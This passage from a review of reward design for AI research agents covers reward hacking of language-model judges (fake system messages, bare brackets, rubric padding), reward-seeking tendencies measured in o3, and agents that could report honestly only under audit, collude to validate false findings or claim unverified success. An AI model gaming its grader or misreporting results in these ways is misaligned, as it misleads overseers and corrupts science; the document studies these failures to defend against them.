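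The exploits in the test set had also appeared during training against earlier judges, and the researchers used the same cases to choose among their many designs. The result therefore shows that the panel resists exploits the researchers already knew about. The panel's own mistakes may be too rare to show up in such a small test. A run on the smaller of the two training sets produces 38,400 ideas (15 passes through 320 questions, with eight ideas per question in each pass). If the panel accepted one bad idea in 1,000, the roughly 120 bad cases in the test would have an 89% chance of missing the problem, but the generator could earn dozens of false rewards in one run. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it works in training.

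Ratings of the trained generator's ideas are better evidence. For 30 open questions from PhD candidates, experts who didn't know which system had written each idea gave the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and the original model's 2.83. Effectiveness rose from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell from 3.29 to 3.13. The generator had evidently not gone back to writing placeholders. But some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the original model wrote only one.

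The panel also rejected 70% of the ideas that the experts considered matches. Salimi and colleagues accept this because a missed reward does less harm than a false one. More fundamentally, the reward no longer measures novelty. A generator that found a better method than the published one would earn nothing, and the researchers warn that the reward may favour proposals resembling well-known work over creative ones. They used papers that appeared after the generator's training data ended, so it couldn't remember the answers and may learn to reason its way to ideas that were new to it. But this reward can't guide an agent whose question has no published answer.

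### Which flaw training exploits first

Judges tend to have many flaws, and a builder would like to know which ones matter most. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from two measurements made before training. GRPO can reinforce a bad pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewards for a pattern at each training step is its exposure:

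exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of responses per step (256 in these experiments), p is the share of the model's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on it. The table shows two of their runs, each with a different judge.

| Run | Pattern | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | yes |
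| A | "Thought process:" and nothing more | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| B | Claim that a theorem proves the answer correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
| B | Fake system message ordering approval | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

In both runs, the model more often produced the exploit that the judge accepted less readily. In run A, it produced the bracket almost four times as often as "Thought process:". In run B, it produced the fake system message more often, though the judge accepted the claim about a theorem three times as readily.

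In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, models solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 patterns that contain no real mathematics, using 471 problems. Their small model almost never produced these patterns naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they added them to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting models. This let them vary how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

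Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, as predicted. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the pattern the model produced most often in only two. The prediction also held in six further runs. In two of these, A and B, the researchers added only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors.

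Blocking a known flaw gave little protection. In four more runs, the researchers rejected one pattern by rule, and each time the generator learned to exploit another. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps. Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. In several runs, the first pattern was later overtaken by one that the judge accepted more often.

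All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Because GRPO scores responses relative to their group, a reward counts for more when few responses earn one. In a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted response is

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only a lone "{", q is 1/8 and A is about 2.5. If it also accepts five honest solutions, q is 6/8 and A is about 0.5. On easy problems, the model earns more by solving them than by cheating.

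Rare rewards may help explain the placeholders in *Debate as Reward*, since almost no idea was earning a reward when the generator started producing placeholders. A stricter judge gives fewer false rewards, but each one has more influence on the generator. Tournaments avoid rare rewards because some idea always wins.

Nobody has shown that exposure predicts exploitation for research ideas. A rule can recognise a lone bracket, but it's much harder to list in advance the ways a proposal can look better than it is, or to measure how often a judge wrongly accepts such proposals. Lyu and colleagues also had to add the patterns artificially, and they trained only one small model. If the principle does carry over, the most worrying habits are those a generator already has. For example, even before its training, the generator later trained on citations reported results for experiments that nobody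 had run.

### Rewards based on checklists

Builders often try to make a judge more reliable by giving it a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. This reward is easier to inspect than one overall score, but a model can still learn to exploit both the judge and the rubric during training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding known biases to a judge:

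reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has a particular irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained a small model with each bias on two sets of tasks, and it exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. They suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two.

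Models began to exploit a bias sooner when the feature it favoured tended to occur in good responses. On one set of tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. The researchers suggest that training first reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies, and later reinforces the feature itself. Technical detail might be such a feature in research proposals. The generators trained on citations and on novelty both began to name more components, which would fit this explanation, although neither experiment tested it.

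The damage was large but not always visible. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias for self-praise, and 36.1 after training with it. But on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by a language model, the model trained on the other set of tasks scored 10.5 with the bias and 8.5 without it. The researchers suspect that the grader rewarded the same habits. A panel of language models that evaluates a trained idea generator could have the same weakness.

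A better judge helps with some of this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with three leading models from different companies. The table shows how often all three rejected the training judge's verdict that a response had newly met a criterion.

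| Training judge | Field | Wrong credits at the start | Wrong credits later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% | no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the other models on 83% of the medical criteria. Both judges mistakenly gave credit to responses that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or were merely on the right topic.

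The stronger judge couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in this study, the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should include. The trained model's responses became more complete, but also much less concise and less accurate. A rubric for research proposals that asked for baselines, a list of risks and a backup plan would probably have the same effect, since a generator can add all of these to a bad idea.

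In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. Removing 30–50% worked best and hardly reduced the reward on the full rubric. This takes little extra effort, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote down. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training. They measure how likely the model is, without the rubric, to write the answers it gives with the rubric. This measure stopped rising at around the same time as the other models' scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

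### Old ideas in new words

A generator can also earn a high novelty score by rewording a published idea. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested the novelty checks of several research agents on 380 disguised copies of published work. All but two of the checks caught at least 338 copies (89%), which suggests that disguised copying is not a serious problem.

However, most of the checks still rejected the copied proposals after the researchers removed the source papers from the search collection, so the rejections had not depended on finding the copied paper. The checks also rejected many of 400 ideas that researchers later published. The original AI Scientist's check rejected 52% of these, its successor's rejected 39%, and the check from another agent, ResearchAgent, rejected 98.5%. A method that examines each claim in a proposal separately did best at catching copies while keeping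 new ideas.

An overly strict check could be a worse training reward than a lenient one, because the few ideas it accepts would each get a large advantage, whatever the reason they passed. The disguised copies in the test also didn't come from a generator trained against the checks. Such a generator would learn to write more copies like the ones that passed.

People can miss copying too. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals by language models as more novel than proposals by people. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts searched for the sources of 50 model-written documents, under instructions to assume that the documents contained plagiarism. The documents included four of the proposals from the earlier study and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The paper concludes that automatic tools, including the commercial service Turnitin, are inadequate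 for detecting plagiarism in such proposals.

An expert who rates novelty while reading can compare the idea only with what they remember, and may mistake unfamiliar wording for an unfamiliar idea. Neither study isolates the effect of persuasive writing, so we can't tell how much of the high rating in the first study came from style. Still, it is risky to train a reward model on ratings from a quick reading, even when experts give them. Searching for sources takes much longer than giving a rating, so it is hard to collect enough careful judgments for training.

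### Separating advice from reward

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, try to prevent exploitation by using different models to advise the generator and to reward it. The generator reads a summary of the papers that a real paper cites, proposes an idea and revises it several times. One model comments on each draft. Another, which also has the real paper's idea, scores each draft and the one before it. The reward is the total improvement over all the revisions:

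R = [S(y₁) − S(y₀)] + [S(y₂) − S(y₁)] + … + [S(y_K) − S(y_K₋₁)]

where y₀ is the first draft, y_K is the last and S is the score.

The commenting model has no part in the scoring, so the generator can't earn reward just by repeating the comments back to it. But training still optimises the ideas against the scoring model, so the generator can learn to exploit that model's biases. Fan and colleagues found that the length of an idea affected its score, so they added a penalty for ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters. Their main experiments don't compare the system with one that uses the same model for comments and scores, so they don't show how much the separation helped.

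The reward could also teach the generator to begin with a bad draft. If the scoring model is consistent, the middle terms cancel and leave S(y_K) − S(y₀), the final draft's score minus the first draft's. A generator that goes from 3 to 7 earns 4, while one that goes from 6 to 8 earns only 2, although its final idea is better. Later drafts beat the first ones in the experiments, but this could be because the revisions were good or because the first drafts were poor.

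Panels of language models preferred the final ideas to the original model's in 81–94% of comparisons, depending on the quality judged. Nine experts in law, education and biotechnology, fields outside the training data, also preferred them for novelty in 69–92% of comparisons, though each field had only 12 to 15 comparisons. The trained model narrowly beat GPT-4o on novelty but lost badly on feasibility, with no wins in education. The method seems to have taught the generator something useful, but these results don't establish that it prevents exploitation.

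### Models that act on what their grader rewards

The exploits described so far can arise by trial and error. A capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and act on that, even in situations it never encountered in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

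To measure the tendency, they make two copies of a model and fine-tune them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses the style and rate₂ is how often the second does. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that simply likes the style would use it equally often in both copies, and the gap would be zero.

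The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, whether the documents set the grader against users or against OpenAI's leadership. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Training also affected honesty in a test where the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

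The measure also gave the expected results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a similar model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to exploit rewards less strongly.

These experiments tested coding style and honesty, and the o3 versions came from a single run, so they don't show that idea generators become reward-seeking. If one did, defences against particular exploits would weaken. Exposure depends on how often a model produced a pattern before training, but a reward-seeking model could start using a pattern as soon as it learned that a new judge rewarded it. Keeping the judge's comments from the generator would also help less, because the generator could guess what the judge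 rewards from its knowledge of reviewers and language models.

In research, a reward-seeking agent could also affect the evidence that people use to check its ideas, because the same agent often proposes a hypothesis, chooses the analysis and writes up the result. If it has learned that graders reward surprising findings, it might report only the one analysis out of ten that gave a surprise. It might also report everything honestly when it expects an audit, so a good record in audits would be weak evidence about its other work. A builder could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test for this more directly. They would teach one copy of the agent that graders reward surprise while scientists want accuracy, teach another copy the reverse, and see whether the two report the same experiment differently.

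## Does selecting for interesting ideas lead away from true ones?

Rewarding surprise increases the share of false findings even if the agent reports every analysis honestly, because surprising claims are usually less likely to be true than expected ones and every test passes some false claims. Evidence from human science is more mixed. In one well-known sample, papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, but a larger sample showed no such link.

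### The arithmetic of a surprising claim

Suppose a test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. An agent applies it to 1,000 claims that beekeepers would expect, such as "treating for mites saves colonies", and to 1,000 that would surprise them, such as "painting hives blue saves colonies". Assume 90% of the expected claims are true, but only 5% of the surprising ones are.

1. Of the expected claims, 900 are true and 100 are false. The test passes 720 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones.
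2. Of the 725 expected claims that pass, 720 are true, or 99.3%.
3. Of the surprising claims, 50 are true and 950 are false. The test passes 40 of the true ones and, on average, 47.5 of the false ones.
4. Of the 87.5 surprising claims that pass, 40 are true, or 46%.

The test is equally accurate in both groups, but the surprising group contains many more false claims for it to pass by mistake.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, write this relationship in terms of odds:

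odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

Here the fraction is 0.80/0.05, so passing the test multiplies a claim's odds of being true by 16. The odds rise from 9:1 to 144:1 for the expected claims and from 1:19 to 16:19 for the surprising ones, which gives the same 46% probability of being true. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the denominator, the rate at which false claims pass. A test that detected every true claim would only raise the factor from 16 to 20, while one that passed 1% of false claims instead of 5% would raise it to 80.

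The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of surprising claims are true. If an agent chose its surprising claims well enough that 30% were true, 87% of the claims that passed would be true.

A single independent replication also raises the share of true claims from 46% to 93%. If the agent repeats the test on new data, about 32 of the 40 true claims pass again, but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones do. This requires 88 more tests and loses 8 true discoveries.

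The replication must not repeat the mistake that produced the first result. Suppose half of the false claims passed because of a confounder also present in the new data, such as keepers feeding the colonies that are already weak. Those claims would pass again, and only 56% of the replicated claims would be true.

### How a reward for surprise shifts the search

An agent that gets no reward for confirming expected claims will use more of its tests on surprising ones. The table shows the results of 1,000 tests as the agent makes this shift. The last column shows the results with a much better verifier in place of the test, one that passes 98% of true claims and only 2% of false ones.

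| Share of tests spent on surprising claims | True findings | False findings | Share true | Share true with the 98% verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 9 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 380 | 26 | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 108 | 43 | 71% | 88% |
| 100% | 40 | 48 | 46% | 72% |

The better verifier misjudges only 2% of claims, but when every claim is surprising, 28% of its findings are false. If every claim were expected, 0.2% would be false. AutoDiscovery's reported figure of 98% does not guarantee that it is as accurate as this verifier, because the figure measures how often programs followed their plans, not how often their conclusions were true.

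A surprise can also come from an expected claim that fails its test. Agarwal and colleagues found that more of AutoDiscovery's surprises overturned a belief than supported one. In the beekeeping example, 275 of the 1,000 expected claims fail. Of these, 95 are false and 180 are true claims that the test missed. If the agent treated every failed test as a refutation, 65% of these surprises would be wrong.

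Repeated attempts make the problem worse. An agent can analyse the same data with different subgroups, controls and statistical methods, and report whichever version works. If it makes m independent attempts, the chance that a false claim passes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

With 20 attempts, 64% of false claims would pass. Nearly every true claim would too, so passing would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.6, and about 8% of the surprising claims that passed would be true. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that generative AI makes such attempts almost free. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) shows how easily one dataset yields plausible hypotheses that contradict each other, and warns that agents may produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them.

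### Do unreliable papers get more citations?

Scientists are also rewarded for interesting results, so their publications are a partial test of what such rewards do. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate positive results from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction for 49.3% of the papers. Thirteen ways of defining success gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false, since the new study may have been faulty or done under importantly different conditions.

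*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals Nature and Science. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year and persisted after the failed replications were published. Only 12% of the later citations to the nonreplicable papers acknowledged the failure.

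Experts who bet on the replications beforehand predicted fairly well which would succeed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers may knowingly accept less reliable results when those results are more interesting. They can't test this explanation with their data, and they use citations to measure interest.

Later work has challenged the citation gap. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022) examined replications of 190 studies, 42% of which succeeded, and found that citations did not predict success. The data favoured no relationship by about 13 to 1. Among the 100 studies whose original results had also been rated for how surprising they were, more surprising results replicated less often, as the arithmetic predicts, but the evidence was too weak to be conclusive.

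*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) also found no link between a paper's citations and its replicability, although papers with more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate. The study estimated replicability for over 14,000 papers with a model trained on the text of 388 replicated studies. A critique, *replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found that the training data contained duplicate papers and that the model's predictions varied with writing style, so these estimates deserve less weight than actual replications.

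Scientists seem to pay some attention to failures. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21. They compared each paper's citations with its own earlier trend, so other criticism of the same work may account for part of the decline. In at least one field, the gap that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found is reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020 got 3.4 more citations on average. But a model counted as reproducible if other people could rerun it and get the same output, which is easier than confirming a finding with new data.

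These studies suggest that citations are a poor predictor of whether a psychology result will replicate, though they don't establish that citations favour false results. Training a generator on such citations would therefore do little to push it toward true claims, even if it didn't push it toward false ones.

### Selection for weak methods

Rewards can also change how researchers work, without anyone deciding to cheat. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath built an evolutionary model of this process. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* summarises their work as showing that academic incentives can cause poor scientific methods to spread.

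Suppose every laboratory tests surprising claims, 5% of which are true. A careful laboratory tests 10 claims a year and mistakenly confirms 5% of the false ones. A careless laboratory spends less time on each study, so it tests 30 claims a year but mistakenly confirms 20% of the false ones. Both confirm 80% of the true claims.

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| True findings per year | 0.4 | 1.2 |
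| False findings per year | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Total findings per year | 0.9 | 6.9 |
| Share of findings that are true | 46% | 17% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost eight times as much. If new laboratories copy existing ones in proportion to how much they publish, carelessness can spread even if every laboratory sincerely believes its results. A careless share that starts at 1% grows to 7% after one round of copying, 39% after two and 83% after three.

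Training could do the same to an agent much faster, because it reinforces whatever habits of analysis came before a reward. In human science, mistakes already lean toward positive results. The 2022 study also checked the statistics in 45,144 psychology articles. Authors had reported 4.8% of statistically nonsignificant results as significant, but only 0.3% of significant results as nonsignificant.

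*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which a check of the agents' code and raw model calls found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This shows that current agents don't always pursue the most impressive claim, though two cases can't show how agents would behave after long training on a reward for interesting findings.

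### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Judges can also overrate untested ideas. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si and colleagues collected research ideas about new ways to prompt language models from 49 experts and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the experts' ideas and 24 of the agent's. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing the source of the ideas. The table gives the ideas' average scores, on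 a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the experiments.

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. The agent's overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the experts. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final leads could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the agent's ideas relative to the experts', but not that the agent's ideas were worse.

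Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the agent's ideas, those scored as more exciting beforehand tended to be scored as less exciting afterwards. An agent that chose among these ideas by their first excitement score would have done worse than one that chose at random.

The reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and methods that barely beat simple alternatives. Six of the agent's proposals included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic evaluations instead. This change accounts for little of the drop, because the conclusions were the same without those six projects.

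The agent used a 2024 model, and ideas about prompting take fewer resources to test than most research, so the gap may differ in size for current models or other fields. But untested ideas are hard to judge more generally. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each containing the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in 10 pairs, and letting it search for related work didn't prevent this.

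### Ineffective ideas and false claims

Si and colleagues measured whether ideas led to good research, not whether claims were true. If a new prompting method doesn't work and the researcher says so, the idea was ineffective but the paper's claim is true. A paper can also make a false claim about a method that works, for example by giving the wrong reason for its success.

Training needs different checks for ideas that don't work and claims that are false. An experiment can show that a method doesn't improve a score, but it may not show that an improvement came from a lucky random seed or that the proposed explanation is wrong. An ineffective idea wastes the time spent on it, while a false claim can also mislead everyone who builds on it. An agent rewarded for promising ideas will produce some that don't work, and if it is also rewarded for impressive results, it has an incentive to report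 that those ideas worked.

### When surprising truths are worth the errors

A defender of rewarding surprise can reply that some discoveries are more valuable to science than others. Confirming for the hundredth time that mites kill bees is almost worthless, while one surprising truth about bees may change how people keep them. This is a strong argument, and a simple comparison shows when it holds.

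Let S be the value of a surprising true finding, E the value of an expected true finding, and C the harm done by a false one. With the original test, 1,000 surprising claims produce 40 true findings and 47.5 false ones, while 1,000 expected claims produce 720 and 5. Testing the surprising claims is better if

40S − 47.5C > 720E − 5C

which simplifies to S > 18E + 1.06C. A surprising truth has to be worth more than 18 expected ones plus slightly more than the harm of one falsehood. If E is close to zero, as it often is in basic research, the trade is good whenever a surprising truth does more than about 1.06 times as much good as a falsehood does harm.

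Replicating the surprising findings changes the condition to roughly S > 22.5E. The harm from falsehoods hardly affects the condition because so few falsehoods survive. Replication removes 45 false findings and loses 8 true ones, so it is worth doing if a falsehood does at least 18% as much harm as a surprising truth does good. Both thresholds ignore the cost of the extra tests.

The harm from a false finding depends on how the finding is used. A laboratory that retests every promising drug loses little to a false alarm. An open-ended agent uses its findings to choose later questions, so a false one can waste many experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this risk. If a new hypothesis depends on three independent findings, each with a 46% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 10%. If each finding has been successfully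 replicated once, the chance rises to about 81%.

### Replication before reward

The most direct remedy is to withhold the reward until a finding has passed a second test. Such checks can have a large effect. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system itself blocked unverified claims, rather than relying on instructions in the prompt.

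Replicating everything would be wasteful, because most findings attract little interest. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations in their first three years. It simulates a community in which scientists mainly replicate findings in the top tenth by citation rate. An agent could similarly explore with single tests that use few resources, and replicate a finding before it earns reward, reaches a reader or becomes the basis for another experiment.

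Agents may also make replication cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) presents Faraday, an agent that replicates papers better than leading coding agents do, and argues that replication is easier to grade reliably than open research. But a replicating agent has to be free to report failure, because if its reward depended on matching the published result, it would learn to confirm false findings too.

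The replicator also needs some independence from the agent that made the discovery. *Agentic Economies* proposes paying bounties for replications and holding funds in escrow until a finding passes, but warns that the two agents could agree to validate a false result and split the payment. Even if they don't collude, two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, so the replicator should use new data and a different model.

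Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend negative controls, which measure how often the whole process reports a discovery when there is nothing to find. A builder could shuffle the survival records among the beehives, so that survival has no connection to anything else, and let the agent search as usual. If the agent announced a discovery in 64 of 100 shuffled datasets, its false-positive rate would be about 64%, even if each test had a rate of 5%. This control detects false discoveries caused by repeated attempts, but not those caused by confounding, because shuffling also removes the link between feeding and weak colonies.

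### Rewarding null results

Rewarding null results would reduce the incentive to turn every analysis into a positive finding, and might counteract the shortage of null hypotheses in models' proposals. *Sound Agentic Science* goes further and recommends that agents concentrate on experiments designed to refute hypotheses.

Rewarding every null result would share a weakness of AutoDiscovery's reward, since both reward the agent for rejecting claims that nobody believed. Of the 1,000 surprising claims in the example, 912 fail the test, and 99% of those are false, so the agent would rarely run out of easy rewards. It could also get null results by running experiments too small to detect anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, some collaborators thought that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

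A null result is more valuable when people had good reason to expect an effect, but then the test has to be stronger. Among claims that people expected to be true but that fail the test, only 35% are false if the test detects 80% of true claims, compared with 91% if it detects 99%. A sensible reward would therefore also require evidence that the experiment would almost certainly have detected the effect if it existed.

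### Separate thresholds for interest and truth

If a builder adds an interest score to an evidence score, a fascinating claim with weak support can outscore a moderately interesting one with strong support. A separate threshold for evidence prevents this, but using the same threshold for every claim isn't enough. The test in the example does that, and most of the surprising claims that pass it are false.

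Less likely claims should require stronger evidence. To be 95% likely to be true after testing, a claim needs odds of 19 to 1. An expected claim starts at 9 to 1, so its odds only have to rise by a factor of 2.1. Passing one test is enough, since each pass multiplies the odds by 16. A surprising claim starts at 1 to 19, so its odds must rise by a factor of 361. Two independent passes multiply them by only 256, so it needs three.

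Human publishing doesn't seem to apply this rule. Journals with higher impact factors, meaning more citations per paper, tend to emphasise novelty, so their claims should need stronger evidence. The 2022 study of citations found that significant results in these journals rested on slightly weaker evidence, though the difference was too small to matter much in practice.

A separate model that gains nothing from the outcome should estimate how likely each claim was before the test, because an agent that made its own estimates could call a wild claim plausible to face a lower threshold. Moderate errors in the estimates would do limited damage. If the model gave claims a 20% chance of being true when the real chance was 5%, the agent would require two passes instead of three, and 93% of the claims that passed would be true instead of more than 99%.

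The timing of the interest score matters too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest wider use of registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's design before anyone collects the data. A builder could likewise set the interest score before the experiment, based on how much people would learn from either answer. The agent would then have an incentive to choose good questions, but it couldn't raise its score by getting the more exciting answer.

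## Does rewarding experimental results remove the problem?

Developers can also drop the judge, have a program carry out each idea, and use the measured result as the reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for two machine learning problems. A proposal could no longer earn a reward just by sounding good, and a search guided by this reward found large improvements. But when the researchers trained an idea generator on the results, it settled on a few easy ideas. They also had to block ways of cheating to raise the score.

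### Turning ideas into experiments

The system starts from a working program, the baseline, and asks for ways to improve it.

1. The generator writes a batch of ideas in ordinary language.
2. For each idea, a language model drafts ten versions of the code change, with up to two rounds of corrections. The system keeps the first version that fits into the baseline program.
3. A scheduler finds free processors and runs the altered program.
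4. The measured performance becomes the idea's score. An idea whose code fails gets 0.

In the pre-training task, the program trained a small language model on web text, and the goal was to reach a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. During the search, each run got 25 minutes and the reward was 1/loss, where loss is the model's error in predicting text it hasn't trained on. In the post-training task, the program used GRPO to teach a small model mathematics, and the reward was the share of validation problems the model solved. The generator could propose anything from a different setting to a new algorithm.

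Most ideas from the strongest models ran, but the success rate depended on which model wrote the code. On the post-training task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them and 42% when GPT-5 did. The reward therefore measures the coding model's skill as well as the idea, and a good idea that is hard to program can score 0.

### What evolutionary search found

The researchers first used the scores to steer an evolutionary search, without changing the generator's weights. At first, half of each batch combined or varied ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the other half had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of combinations and variations grew over ten rounds.

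| Task | Baseline | Best idea found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training, time to reach the target | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The search's lead of 0.6 points could be luck, because the researchers picked the best of 500 ideas using the same problems that measured its accuracy. The improvement over the baseline is much too large to be luck. On pre-training, the best human program on a public leaderboard was still about nine times as fast as the search's best program.

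Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the winning post-training method in the second round by removing two parts of GRPO and then tuning the settings. Sonnet and GPT-5 soon stopped improving, while Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas. When GPT-5 worked on pre-training, the search also clearly beat sampling the same number of ideas without feedback, so the model was using the earlier results.

### Why training improved the average but not the best

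Si and colleagues then used the same scores to train the open model Qwen3-30B with GRPO. Each step compared 256 ideas for the post-training task or 128 for the pre-training task, using up to 1,024 processors at once.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, post-training | 0.253 | 0.343 |
| Average reward, pre-training | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| Best reward in each batch, both tasks | – | no clear upward trend |
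| Pre-training ideas of the two commonest types | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

One type of idea replaced the network's method of rescaling its internal numbers with another, and the other type averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Both are easy to program. Their share of the ideas rose from 40% to 93%. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few types during training.

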